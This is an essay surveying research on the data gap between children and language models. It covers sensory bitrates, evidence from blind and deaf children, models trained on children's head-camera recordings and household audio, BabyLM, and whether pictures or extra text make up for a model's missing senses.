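A model trained on 40 trillion tokens has received about 370,000 times as many words as an average twelve-year-old, using Frank's estimate of how many words children hear. The child has received more data when measured in bytes, so the model would have no data advantage if all bytes were equally useful to a learner.

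### Why bytes may be the wrong unit

Visual data is not all equally useful. Koch and colleagues note that their natural films produced lower information rates than earlier experiments had found with white noise, which looks like the static on an untuned television. On LeCun's measure, then, a child who grew up watching static would take in more data than one who grew up in an ordinary home.

Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on why brains and neural networks learn differently, calls the raw sensory bitrate "meaningless" because most of the input is predictable. Someone who spends an hour in a room looking at a screen receives billions of bits, nearly all of them the same as a moment before. Gwern adds that estimates of a picture's content are usually a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, and that fairly small models learn to handle pictures.

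When Fridman suggested to LeCun that language is already compressed and so holds more information per byte, LeCun agreed but argued that redundancy is an advantage. His preferred systems learn by predicting hidden parts of their input from the rest. This works only if the parts are related, and the more related they are, the more structure the system can find. A film of a rolling ball is redundant because balls roll in regular ways, so a system that uses this redundancy to predict the film learns something about how balls move.

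He is right about that, but his calculation still doesn't work. If the structure in the input is what matters, the calculation should measure that structure instead of counting bytes. Static has no structure, yet it scores highest in a count of bytes. Thousands of hours of looking at the same bedroom ceiling also add a lot to the total but little to a child's understanding.

Zheng and Meister go to the other extreme and count only what a person can use. An expert typist copies 120 words a minute, which at five letters a word and one bit a letter is 10 bits a second. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded needed about 5.5 seconds to take in the 65 bits that describe a scrambled cube, a rate of 12 bits a second. Most of the other activities in their survey, from card memorising to computer games, are within a small factor of 10 bits a second, while the light-sensitive cells of one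 eye can pass on more than a billion bits a second. A person who absorbed 10 bits a second for a hundred years, without sleeping, would take in less than 4 gigabytes.

On that measure a twelve-year-old has absorbed at most 0.25 gigabytes, and the model's text is 80,000 times larger. This probably errs in the other direction, by undercounting what a child learns. The survey covers tasks with a right answer that people can report or act on, and a child might learn a good deal from sights she could never describe. Zheng and Meister consider this possible but know of no convincing account of how it would work. They cite experiments in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted, but learning that edges are mostly vertical takes only about two bits. A fair comparison would also set what the child absorbs against what the model retains from its text, not against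 the whole text.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of sensory tokens by adulthood, but he doesn't give his method. A total of 100 billion would be about 260 tokens per waking second, or a new picture every few seconds if Gwern's figures are right. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens has 150,000 times as much data as a person if only Patel's 200 million tokens of language are counted, but about 300 times as much if the 100 billion sensory tokens are added. Depending on the unit, counting the senses can therefore put the child ahead by 15 to 1 or behind by 300 to 1 or even 80,000 to 1, and nobody has shown that any of these units tracks how much there is to learn.

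To be consistent, anyone who counts what a child sees must also count the images a model is trained on, and the developers of most leading chatbots now train them on images as well as text. In his 2026 lecture, LeCun mentions V-JEPA 2, a model that learned from a million hours of video, 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake. He also says there that robots don't come close to what a house cat can do. If he is right, a large quantity of visual data is not enough to produce a cat's abilities, let alone a child's.

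### Children and adults born blind

People born blind offer a more direct test, because they grow up without the input that makes up nearly all of LeCun's total. Hearing replaces few of those bytes, since the two auditory nerves have about 60,000 fibres between them, compared with two million in the optic nerves. If the volume of sensory data made people intelligent, blindness from birth should severely impair intelligence. Patel and Gwern both point out that it doesn't. Neither cites a study, but blind lawyers, programmers and mathematicians are enough to show that a person can reach high general ability without ever having seen.

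Blindness seems to slow early language learning. *The role of vision in the acquisition of words* (Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson, 2024) compared vocabulary checklists from the parents of 40 children born blind, aged between 7 months and almost 5 years, with checklists for 6,574 sighted children. On average the blind children were about half a year behind in the words they said, though they varied a great deal. The two groups knew much the same kinds of words, with no reliable difference in the mix of nouns and verbs, in the topics or in how concrete the words were.

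This result gives a rough estimate of how many words sight is worth, at least for early vocabulary. The blind children were two years old on average. At Frank's rate, a two-year-old has heard 13.5 million words, and a child half a year younger has heard 10.1 million. If blind children hear as much speech as sighted ones, they needed about a third more words to reach the same vocabulary. The difference could be larger for other abilities, but a third more words is very small compared with a gap of several hundred thousand to one.

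As adults, blind people know a surprising amount about what things look like. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 adults born blind and two groups of sighted adults to sort animals by shape, skin texture and colour, and to rank them by size. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed, except about colour. Colour was also what sighted people found easiest to put into words, so the blind participants can't simply have been remembering descriptions. Their answers fitted the explanation that they inferred an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it was. For instance, they judged bats to have the texture of mammals and the shape of birds.

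A second experiment found that blind adults can lack particular facts about colour yet understand what colours are for and when to expect them. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) report that blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But they were just as likely to judge that two bananas, or two stop signs, would share a colour while two cars might not, and they gave similar reasons.

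### Deaf children with and without early sign language

Deaf children are the opposite case. A deaf child with good eyesight receives all the visual input LeCun counts, but may get very little language. Most deaf children have hearing parents, few of whom know a sign language when the child is born, and some children are not exposed to one until they start school.

How early deaf children first meet sign language makes a large difference to their vocabulary. Caselli, Pyers and Lieberman (2021), in *Deaf Children of Hearing Parents Have Age-Level Vocabulary Growth When Exposed to American Sign Language by 6 Months of Age*, compared 78 deaf and hard-of-hearing children of hearing parents with 104 whose deaf parents signed to them. Children who first met American Sign Language in their first six months had vocabularies that grew as expected for their age. Those who met it between six months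 and three years produced fewer signs, though they were catching up quickly.

After longer delays, people may never catch up. Mayberry, Lock and Kazmi (2002), in *Linguistic ability and early language exposure*, compared deaf adults who had all learned American Sign Language late. Some were born hearing and learned to speak before they became deaf. Others had little language of any kind in early childhood, and they did much worse on tests of sign language grammar. In English, deaf adults who had signed from infancy did about as well as hearing people who had learned it as a second language, and both groups did better than deaf adults without an early language. So an early language helps a person learn a later one, even when one is spoken and the other signed.

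The effects reach beyond grammar. Schick, de Villiers and colleagues (2007), in *Language and Theory of Mind*, tested whether 176 deaf children aged about four to eight understood that someone else can hold a false belief. Deaf children of deaf parents did as well as hearing children their age. Deaf children of hearing parents were behind, whether they signed or spoke. Children with larger vocabularies did better.

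These results and those from blind children are hard to explain by counting bytes. By age four, an average child has heard about 27 million words, or some 72 megabytes at two bytes a token. By LeCun's revised figures, the child has also seen 115 terabytes, 1.6 million times as much. Yet blind toddlers, who miss the visual data, are roughly half a year behind in vocabulary, while missing the language data can do lasting damage to a person's command of any language. Timing explains part of this, since exposure to language at ten does not make up for exposure missed at two. A child without a shared language also misses years of ordinary conversation.

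Patel also argues that deaf people who only sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language and are fully intelligent, so even 200 million is more than a person needs. This argument is doubtful for people who grew up signing. Bellugi and Fischer (1972), in *A comparison of sign language and spoken language*, found that signers produce fewer signs per second than speakers produce words, but make about as many statements in the same time. A deaf child in a signing family may therefore have a lower token count without having had less said to her. By contrast, Mayberry, Lock and Kazmi found lasting difficulties in deaf people who got little language early on.

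### Losing more than one sense

Helen Keller, who was deafblind, learned language from the age of six through words spelled into her hand and later earned a university degree. She is a weaker counterexample to LeCun than she seems, because she could see and hear until she fell ill at 19 months. On LeCun's 2024 figures, she had seen about 450 terabytes of data by then, over twenty times as much as his language model was trained on. Even on the revised figures, she had seen about half the model's total. People who are deafblind from birth would be a better test, but there are few of them, many have other disabilities, and most of what is known about them comes from individual cases.

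Touch seems harder to do without than sight, because blind and deafblind people rely on it so heavily, but one reported case suggests that a sighted person can be reasonably intelligent without it. A comment thread on the blog Dynomight discusses KS, a woman who has reportedly had no sense of touch since birth and no proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. She is reasonably intelligent and seems to use her eyes to do part of what proprioception does for other people. The commenter warns that this is one person described in one paper.

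These cases are evidence against the idea that people are intelligent because of how much they see, but they don't show that a learner could do without perception. A blind toddler still hears the word "cup" while holding a cup, and she can drop it and find out what happens. LeCun says only that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, not necessarily a physical one, and the intelligence of blind people is consistent with that. No human case resembles a model trained on text alone, since even Keller could handle the things her teacher named and ask about them.

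## Models trained on recordings from children's lives

Blind children show how much a learner can do without sight. Other experiments add visual input to a model by training it on video from small cameras that children wear on their heads. The video captures part of what a child saw and is paired with what people were saying at the time. Much of this work uses SAYCam, which *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) describes as 415 hours of video from three children aged 6 to 32 months.

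### Sixty-one hours of one child's life

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a model on footage of one of these children between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours with transcripts, about 1 per cent of the child's waking time over that period, gave them 600,000 still frames and 37,500 utterances. The utterances contain some 225,000 words, as many as an average child hears in twelve days at Frank's rate.

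The model has two networks. An image encoder turns each frame into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns each utterance into a list of the same length. Training moves the two lists closer together when the frame and the utterance come from the same moment, and further apart when they don't. The training data has no labels showing which object a word refers to. But if people often say "ball" when a ball is in view, and the other words and objects vary, the numbers for "ball" end up close to the numbers for pictures of balls. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning. They disagree about whether it is enough for children to start learning words or whether they also need built-in assumptions, such as that different words have different meanings.

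Vong and colleagues tested the model by giving it a word and four frames from the child's video, one of which showed what the word named. The model chose the frame whose vector was closest to the word's. This test covered 22 concepts, including ball, crib, stairs and sand. A harder test covered 64 concepts and used new pictures, each of a single object on a white background. Random guessing would score 25 per cent on both tests.

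| Model | Frames from the child's video (% correct) | New pictures (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Vong and colleagues' model | 61.6 | 34.7 |
| Same model, with frames and utterances paired at random | 26.7 | 25.6 |
| Same model, with an untrained image encoder | 38.0 | 23.4 |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned web images | 66.7 | 99.4 |
| Classifier trained on hand-labelled pictures | 81.6 | 90.7 |

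When speech and video were paired at random, the model's performance fell to roughly the level of guessing, so it had learned from the timing of what people said and not just from a large amount of video.

CLIP, an OpenAI model, learned from about 10,000 times as many captions as the child's model had utterances, yet it did only five points better on the child's own video. This small gap is weak evidence that the child's model learned efficiently, because the frames came from one household and a model can do well on them by learning to recognise one particular crib and one particular car. The categories also overlap, since a single frame might show a toy, a floor and a room, and this probably lowers CLIP's score. On the new pictures, CLIP was almost perfect, while the child's model was ten points above guessing. With the extra data, CLIP learned to recognise a chair anywhere, which a two-year-old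 can also do.

Vong and colleagues estimated how much a learner gets from ordinary talk compared with correct labels. They trained a simple classifier on a small set of frames labeled with the right word, and it did slightly better than their model. From the number of examples each had used, they calculated that one label is as informative as at least seven mentions in conversation. Parents talk about things out of sight, or say "spoon" while five other objects are in view, so a learner needs several mentions to get the information in one label.

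### What the model did not learn

On the new pictures, the model scored above 50 per cent for 16 of the 64 words and did better than guessing for another 42. The training data contained 481 examples of "ball" but only three each of "desk", "pizza" and "kayak". Some mistakes came from how people in the household used words. They mainly said "hand" while the child was playing with sand, so the model came to associate "hand" with sand.

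Both tests used only nouns for visible things. Vong and colleagues did not test the model on grammar, and they acknowledge that training on still frames probably makes verbs and abstract words harder to learn. The model was also trained on transcripts, which already mark word boundaries, whereas a child hears continuous sound. Vong and colleagues conclude that a learner can make real progress on word learning without strong built-in assumptions. Their results support this for a few dozen nouns, at an age when children understand about 300 words.

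A head camera points where the child is facing, and the child often turns towards whatever is interesting or under discussion. The footage therefore reflects some of the child's own choices. A model trained on it benefits from those choices without making any itself, so this is not purely a test of sight.

### More children and more hours

In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) used automatic transcription to get seven times as much text from SAYCam, and repeated the experiment with each of the three children's recordings. According to *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026), the finding held for all three children and for several network designs. The 2026 paper also points out a limitation of this line of work: the models see their data in shuffled order and many times over.

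A newer collection, BabyView, has sharper video and many more families. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (October 2026) used 2,441 hours of it from 48 children. The study found that matching words to scenes is a workable way to learn early nouns. The main limitation is that vision models have trouble learning to recognise things reliably from children's video. This makes it difficult to measure what sight contributes to language, because a model that recognises objects poorly cannot get much help from images.

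Even 2,441 hours is little compared with what a child experiences. It averages about 51 hours per child, or four days of waking life at twelve hours a day. The recordings from all 48 children combined would cover less than seven months of one child's waking life.

### What the transcripts teach without the video

Two other studies of BabyView use only the transcripts, so they can't measure what the video adds. They show how well a model performs with the words alone, which is the baseline a model with video has to beat.

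Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained models on speech recorded in 20 English-speaking families. Each family's recordings contained between about 1,000 and 725,000 tokens, for a total of 2.8 million. They tested grammar with Zorro, a collection of minimal pairs that uses simple vocabulary, and left out items containing words that never occur in the recordings. GPT-2 averaged 55 per cent when trained on a single family and reached 67 per cent with all 20, where guessing would give 50. GPT-BERT, which did very well in the BabyLM challenge, also reached 67 per cent with all the families, so its advantage may appear only with more text.

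Every model scored about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, on a test of everyday knowledge about people, objects and space. Feng and colleagues suggest that conversation at home may be too narrow to teach models about the wider world. The amount of data also matters. Scores on all their tests rose steadily when they trained the same model designs on more children's dialogue written by GPT-4, from 10 to 200 million words, although the dialogues presumably also carried some of GPT-4's knowledge.

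They also checked whether the words their models predicted poorly were the ones children start to say late. The two were somewhat related, but a model's predictions were never a better guide to when children learn a word than a count of how often the word occurs.

In the October 2026 study *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank used a newer release of BabyView with 4.67 million words, about as many as an average child hears in eight months. They trained a separate set of small GPT-2 models on 100,000 words from each of 16 children's recordings. Every child's models predicted speech from that child's home better than speech from other homes, by an average of 0.77 bits per word. This means a model gave a typical word about 1.7 times as much probability in speech from that child's home as in speech from other homes.

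Most of that advantage comes from vocabulary. Words that never occurred in a model's training text made up 6 per cent of the test and accounted for 95 per cent of the difference. They include names, words for rare objects, expressions that only one family uses and some transcription errors. A much simpler program, which counts how often sequences of up to five words occur, produced nearly the same pattern of similarities between homes.

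Feng and Frank then kept the total at 100,000 words and varied the number of children whose recordings supplied them, from one to 18. With more children, the models got better at predicting a mixed sample of speech from all the homes, but showed no clear improvement on grammar. With 250,000 words, there were hints of a gain on one version of the grammar score but none on another test. Models this small have learned so little grammar that the experiment could easily miss a benefit from using more children's recordings.

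Models trained on BabyView's real transcripts generally did better on grammar than models trained on artificial dialogues, mostly because they did much better on words like "any" and "ever", which are restricted to negative sentences, questions and a few other settings. Models trained on the artificial dialogues were often better at judging which words have similar meanings. This may be because people at home rarely describe what everyone in the room can see, though the study didn't test this explanation. A transcript of "put it back in there" doesn't identify the object or the place, but the child can see both. If the explanation is right, video should help more with word meanings and everyday knowledge than with grammar.

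### A thousand days in eight homes

Head cameras record only scattered hours of a child's life, but Uri Hasson's group at Princeton has tried to record nearly everything by installing cameras and microphones in the main rooms of 15 American homes. In the group's First 1,000 Days project, the equipment ran for 12 to 14 hours a day from soon after each child's birth. *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026) covers the eight children whose recordings the group has finished processing. The equipment ran on 495 to 990 days for each of these children (median 960) and yielded between 6 and 27 million words per child. *Science* had published the study by early November 2026, according to a Russian news report, *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026).

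The models learned from synthetic speech, without the video. Household recordings are full of echoes and background noise, so the team transcribed the speech and had a program read it aloud in eight female voices, one of which imitated the child's mother. This removed the noise but also the original intonation.

Each child's model had two main parts. The first divided the sound into units of 20 milliseconds or more and sorted them into 512 categories that it discovered on its own. The second learned to predict the next unit from the ones before. The speech arrived in its original order, in daily portions that grew from two hours to eight by the age of 14 months. After each portion, the model went back over a sample of earlier speech, weighted toward recent days. After about 15 months of simulated time, the model for a child the team calls Coral had categories corresponding to 38 of the 39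 English speech sounds the team distinguishes.

The team compared vocabularies using a checklist of 649 common words. Each month, parents marked the words their child understood. A model got credit for a word once it had correctly predicted the word's sounds at least 15 times in speech it had not yet trained on. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each child's vocabulary growth and another to the model's. The average gap between when the two curves reached the same vocabulary size was 22 days, with averages for individual children ranging from 15 to 56 days.

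The match is less remarkable than it looks because the researchers used the children's vocabulary data to set up the models. They chose how often each model updates its weights based on the age at which its child understood 50 words. They timed the start of serious word learning by the age at which the child knew half the list, and picked whichever of four amounts of repetition gave the best fit. With these settings, a model would be expected to reach half the list at about the right time. The researchers did not directly set the steepness of the curve, and the models matched the children only partly on this measure, starting late and then learning too fast. Some of the data are also extrapolated, because parents stopped reporting comprehension at 16 months, and for three of the children the speech ran out after 14 to 20 months of simulated time.

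The two vocabularies also reflect different kinds of knowledge. A parent who ticks "ball" is reporting that the child understands the word. A model that predicts the sounds of "ball" has learned when the word tends to come up, which it can do without knowing what the word means. Vong and colleagues' model had the reverse limitation, since it connected words to pictures but got its words ready-made from a transcript.

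The most useful result for the data gap is that a model can fail completely on a small sample of a child's daily speech and succeed when given most of it. Coral's model learned none of the 649 words in two years when it received 10 per cent of the daily speech, a little under an hour. With 30 per cent it learned 80, and with 70 per cent it learned about nine tenths as many as with all of it. The threshold may differ for other models. Vong and colleagues' model learned from a far smaller share, but it had transcripts and could go over them many times.

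Coral's model also needed repetition. It learned words poorly with one to five passes over the speech, and further repetition made little difference after 25 to 30. Coral heard about 10 million words a year, so 25 passes amount to 250 million, which an average child would need 37 years to hear. Raviv and colleagues justify the repetition much as the BabyLM organisers did, by pointing to replay in the brain. That is an even larger assumption here than for BabyLM, which now allows only ten passes.

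### The BabyLM image-and-text track

The BabyLM Challenge has tried to answer the question by adding pictures to models whose grammar the organisers already know how to test. The call for papers for the second BabyLM Challenge (2024) set up a track for models that learn from both images and text. The organisers supplied a dataset that was half ordinary text and half pictures with captions. Models had to be able to assign a probability to a sentence paired with an image, and the organisers scored them on both text-only tests and tests with pictures.

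Only three teams entered the multimodal track, submitting eight models. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* reports that none of them beat the organisers' own models, so there was no winner. No entry that year used images to raise its language scores above those of the organisers' models.

*Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025) is about how to keep a model from getting worse at language when it also learns from images. Of the 100 million words in its training data, 50 million were the first half of the usual BabyLM text, and the rest were captions, which contain few questions, pronouns or long sentences. If a model trained on this mixture does worse on grammar than one trained on 100 million words of ordinary text, the cause may be the captions rather than the images. Measuring the effect of the images alone would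 require training a second model on the same text, captions included, without the images.

The pictures also have little to do with childhood. Most are photographs from the web, with descriptions written for other purposes. A child who watches her father pour the milk while he talks about it sees a sequence of events in a familiar kitchen and hears a speaker who knows what she is looking at.

### Whether sight helps with grammar

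These results could mean that sight contributes little to grammar, or that the experiments are too weak to detect what it contributes. The second reading fits the head-camera work better, because those studies tested the models trained with video on nouns and gave grammar tests only to models trained on transcripts alone. None of these studies compared the grammar of two models trained on the same words, one with the child's video and one without.

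If sight helps with grammar, it probably does so by showing who did what to whom. A toddler who sees a dog chase a cat and hears someone say so can work out that English puts the chaser first. Still frames lose most of that information, just as they lose the difference between opening a door and closing it. Learning grammar this way is even harder for models because the recordings contain only small samples of a child's day and models have trouble learning to see from such footage.

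The first reading has better support outside these experiments. Text-only models in the BabyLM challenge score over 80 per cent on tests of common grammar, and people born blind learn to speak grammatically. Sight can therefore hardly be necessary for grammar, though it might still reduce the number of words a learner needs. The half-year delay in blind toddlers' vocabulary suggests a modest reduction for early words, which would not show up in models that score barely above guessing.

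The First 1,000 Days project could provide a proper test of what vision adds, because it recorded video as well as audio. Raviv and colleagues plan to add visual input to their models and extend them to grammar. The cameras are fixed to the rooms and don't show what the child was looking at, but two models trained on the same child's recordings, one with the video and one without, would finally differ only in their visual input.

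## Whether extra text makes up for missing senses

One can accept that children learn from far fewer words than language models but deny that they learn more efficiently, on the grounds that the models need the extra words to make up for missing senses. According to this compensation argument, a learner that has only text can recover much of what people have seen, touched and tasted, because people write about it, but the learner has to infer from many sentences what a child gets from one look.

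In an essay on the forum LessWrong, Knoche argues that a child learns most of what a word means without language and then attaches the label, while a text-only model has to work out the meaning from the words that occur nearby. This matters, according to Moore (2022) in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, because some researchers take the data gap as proof that language models are learning the wrong thing. If children have plenty to learn from besides words, that conclusion may apply only to models trained on text alone.

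### "Zebra" from both sides

A three-year-old who has never seen a zebra already knows a lot that will help her recognise one. She can pick out a horse from any angle, she knows what stripes look like from her own shirt, and she expects an animal to keep its shape when it walks away. If someone points at a picture and says "zebra", she may need only that one look to recognise zebras afterwards.

A model trained only on text has to learn what a zebra is from sentences about zebras. One sentence describes a lion chasing a zebra, which would fit an antelope just as well. Another says that zebras graze in a herd, as cows do. A third mentions a pedestrian on a zebra crossing, which hints at stripes if the model has learned what a crossing looks like. Each sentence rules out a few possibilities, and after enough of them little is left except a striped, horse-like animal. Few writers mention that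 a zebra has four legs, so the model has to infer that from text about similar animals.

The child and the model differ less than they seem to, because both build on earlier learning. The child needs only one look because she has spent three years looking at other things. Late in training, once the model has a good grasp of "horse" and "stripe", the sentence "A zebra looks like a horse with black and white stripes" gives it most of what the picture gives the child. Knoche points out that large models often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example in the prompt. A model without senses should therefore need a lot of text to learn basics such as shape, colour and size, but much less for each new animal.

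If the compensation argument is right, models trained only on text should learn a lot about how things look. Adding pictures should help a model trained on little text but hardly help one trained on a lot. Anything people perceive but don't put into words should remain hard for a text-only model, however much text it is trained on.

*Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026), a study of programs that classify things using two kinds of input, calls information redundant if either input would supply it, unique if only one does, and synergistic if it requires both together. More text can replace pictures only where the information is redundant.

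### Colour and space from text alone

Colour is a good test because nobody can hear or feel it. A model that has learned how colours look should treat "red" as closer to "orange" than to "green". *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) studies this question, and *The Grounding Gap* (2026) cites it as evidence that models can recover some of the structure of colour from text. A perfect match was unlikely because how people use colour words depends on much besides what they see.

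Qiu (2025) reports more broadly that language models organised concepts in a way that fitted human judgements and resembled patterns of brain activity, though they had learned only by predicting text.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, trained pairs of models on a mixture of ordinary text and illustrated web pages. One model in each pair got the pictures, while the other got a blank in place of every picture. The models given blanks still got better at spatial problems posed in words, such as finding a route and keeping track of where objects are, as their size and the amount of training text increased.

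Part of the reason may be that the text is more varied than people assume. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, concede that text lacks the richness of what a child perceives. But they point out that models now learn from almost the whole internet, including messages and posts that come close to live conversation, not just books and newspapers. They also reject the idea that a system trained on strings of words can represent only strings of words, because the same reasoning would imply that people who learn a language by ear can represent only sounds.

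Text-only models recover perceptual structure. This supports the claim that text contains the information, but doesn't show how many words a model needs to extract it.

### Pictures help when text is scarce

In *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023) measured how the value of pictures changes with the amount of text. They trained small networks on captioned photographs from the web and varied the number of captions from 4,300 to 2.1 million. At Frank's estimated average rate, a child would hear the smallest set's 64,000 words in less than four days and the largest set's 32 million in nearly five years.

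Zhuang and colleagues trained some models on the captions alone. They trained others on the photographs too, using each word of a caption as a separate label for the picture, and a further group on the photographs with whole captions. They then tested what the models had learned about words.

With little data, the models that learned from pictures and single words did better than the text-only models on two tests. One measured how well the models' judgements of how closely two words are related matched people's. The other tested basic facts, such as that apples are edible and elephants are large. The advantage disappeared as the amount of caption text grew, and with the largest set, about 50 million tokens, the text-only models did as well or better on both tests.

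On two other tests the pictures did not help even at the start. Models that had learned from pictures and single words were worse at telling whether two words were synonyms, opposites or related in some other way. At identifying nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, they barely beat a baseline that used only how common each word was. This is unsurprising, because splitting a caption into single words destroys the word order, and a photograph doesn't show what a preposition is.

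Adding photographs to whole sentences brought little or no improvement over text alone. One design did much worse with whole captions than with single words. Another made nearly the same judgements as the text-only model, which suggests that it had learned almost everything from the captions. A further test measured whether models rated a sensible sentence such as "Wear your shoes" above an odd one such as "Eat your shoes", and the models with pictures mostly did worse than those without.

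The pictures helped most with concrete nouns. They made the models worse on verbs, probably because a still photograph shows little of an action. They also didn't help with colour words, where one would most expect them to. Zhuang and colleagues suggest this is because people put all colour words in one category, while the models judged them by how different the colours look.

*Language with Vision* (2022) reports the same general pattern. Pictures substantially improved the representations of word meaning in a model trained on little text, but models trained on far more text than any person encounters did not need them.

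These results fit the compensation argument well, but they may understate how much sight helps a child. A caption describes its picture, so the text-only models were trained on the kind of text that best replaces a photograph. Talk at home describes far less of what people can see. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that current models make poor use of pictures, and they mention that children see moving scenes and have touch, taste and smell.

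### Pictures added to billions of words

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* how much text training pictures can replace. They trained models on up to 250 billion tokens of text and added illustrated material amounting to 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the text. The models with illustrated material needed about 5, 8 and 10 per cent less computing power for text training, respectively, to predict ordinary text as well as models trained on text alone. But they used 5, 10 and 17 per cent more computing power in total, because they also had to process the illustrated material.

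Even if the whole saving were in text, a model given illustrated material would still need nine words for every ten a text-only model needs. The illustrated material also contains words, so the saving might not come from the pictures at all.

The October experiment separated the effect of the pictures from that of the extra words. Both models in a pair had the same captions and text in the same order, so only the pictures differed. On ordinary text, blanking out the pictures changed the error by at most 0.13 per cent, and on average by almost nothing. Average scores on fifteen tests of language, knowledge, mathematics and programming were also close. The saving in the July study therefore probably came from the extra words.

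Pictures did help the models predict the text that accompanied them, and they helped more as computing power increased. Without the pictures, the error on this text was between 3 and 4 per cent higher with the least computing power tested, and 8 per cent higher with the most. However, having a photograph makes its caption easier to predict, so the improvement may not mean that the models learned anything lasting about language.

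These experiments also bear on an objection by Gwern. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, he argues that if rich sensory input explained why humans need so little data, adding other kinds of input to a model should have changed its scaling law. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data, or from the computing power used. Wu and colleagues used the form

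error = E + (K / C)^β

where C is computing power, E is the error that remains however much of it one uses, and K and β are fitted numbers. The exponent β determines how quickly the rest of the error shrinks. They found a β of 0.198 for ordinary text, which means that halving the reducible part of the error takes about 33 times as much computing power. A learner that needed much less would have a larger β or a much smaller K.

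Gwern writes that adding other kinds of input has not changed such exponents much. He gives no figures, but the October experiment supports him, since β was 0.198 with both the pictures and the blanks. On embodiment, he writes that training on data from robots has so far not helped models with other tasks, while robots have benefited considerably from models trained on text.

This is good evidence against the view that pictures make large language models much more efficient. It is weaker evidence against the compensation argument, which predicts that pictures add little once there is enough text. Wu and colleagues used 250 billion tokens, about 5,600 times as many words as an average five-year-old has heard. At that scale, a model may already have learned from text most of what the photographs could teach it about language. Deciding between the two explanations would require repeating the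 experiment with blanks on a few million words.

It may also matter how closely a picture matches the words that come with it. A child often hears a word while looking at the thing it names, whereas a photograph on a web page may have little to do with the paragraph next to it. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, synergistic information, which neither input provides alone, became available only from paired examples, in which both inputs describe the same thing, and only after the number of pairs had passed a threshold. The tasks were classification problems, so the result may not carry over to language.

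The pictures did make some difference in the text-only tests. Wu and colleagues' largest model outperformed its counterpart with blanks more consistently on problems that involved locating objects, navigating and planning a series of moves than on geometry and everyday physical knowledge. Since both models were trained on the same text, the first seems to have learned something about space from pictures that the second had not yet learned from words.

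### What people perceive but seldom write down

Writers rarely mention which muscles they use to pick a flower. If text-only models have gaps that more text can't fill, those gaps are likely to be in bodily knowledge of this kind.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, looked for such gaps across about 4,400 words. They used two existing datasets in which people had rated each word on scales such as how exciting it is, and how much they experience the thing it names by smell or, on a separate scale, by using their legs. They gave the same instructions to four models. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had been trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also been trained on images.

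People disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues asked whether a model agreed with an individual person about as well as two people agreed with each other. The table shows how many comparisons gave no evidence that the model did worse.

| Type of scale | Examples | Comparisons at human level |
|---|---|---|
| Not directly about the senses or the body | Pleasantness, excitement, size | 16 of 28 |
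| Sensory | Sight, touch, taste | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | Hand and arm, foot and leg | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 had all six successes on the sensory and motor scales, and the two text-only models had none. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at more than 0.90 for pleasantness, but only 0.38 for the foot and leg and 0.27 for sight. GPT-4 reached 0.58 for the foot and leg and 0.76 for sight.

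Xu and colleagues attribute much of GPT-4's improvement to its training on images. GPT-4 improved most on the scales where people's ratings were closely related to sight, such as how easy a thing is to imagine. How closely a scale was related to sight accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in improvement between scales for GPT-4, and 26 per cent for Google's pair of models.

The comparison is a weak test of whether images help, however, because GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways, many of them undisclosed. The results for taste suggest that those other differences matter. In people's ratings, taste is almost unrelated to sight, and photographs can teach little about it. Yet GPT-3.5 fell far short of human agreement on taste, and GPT-4 practically reached it. Gemini, which had learned from images and video, still did badly on taste, touch and even sight. Something other than images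 must have helped GPT-4 with taste, and more or better text is an obvious candidate. If so, a model can learn this knowledge from text, but it needs more or better text than GPT-3.5 had.

Newer models still differ from people when they have to produce their own answers. *The Grounding Gap* repeats two psychological experiments on 21 models, including some of the most advanced. Participants list the properties they associate with an abstract concept, and people often mention bodily feelings and social situations. The models' lists differed greatly and consistently from people's. The paper also found features related to the senses, inner states and social life inside two of Google's smaller models. The models may therefore have some of this knowledge but not produce it unprompted, which a lack of senses doesn't obviously explain.

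### How many words a look is worth

The compensation argument depends on an exchange rate, which is the number of words a learner without sight needs for each word a sighted learner needs to reach the same ability. To explain the whole data gap between an average five-year-old and a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, the rate would have to be about 670,000. For a well-read twenty-year-old, it would have to be 56,000. Nobody has measured a rate anywhere near that high, although the studies allow some rough estimates.

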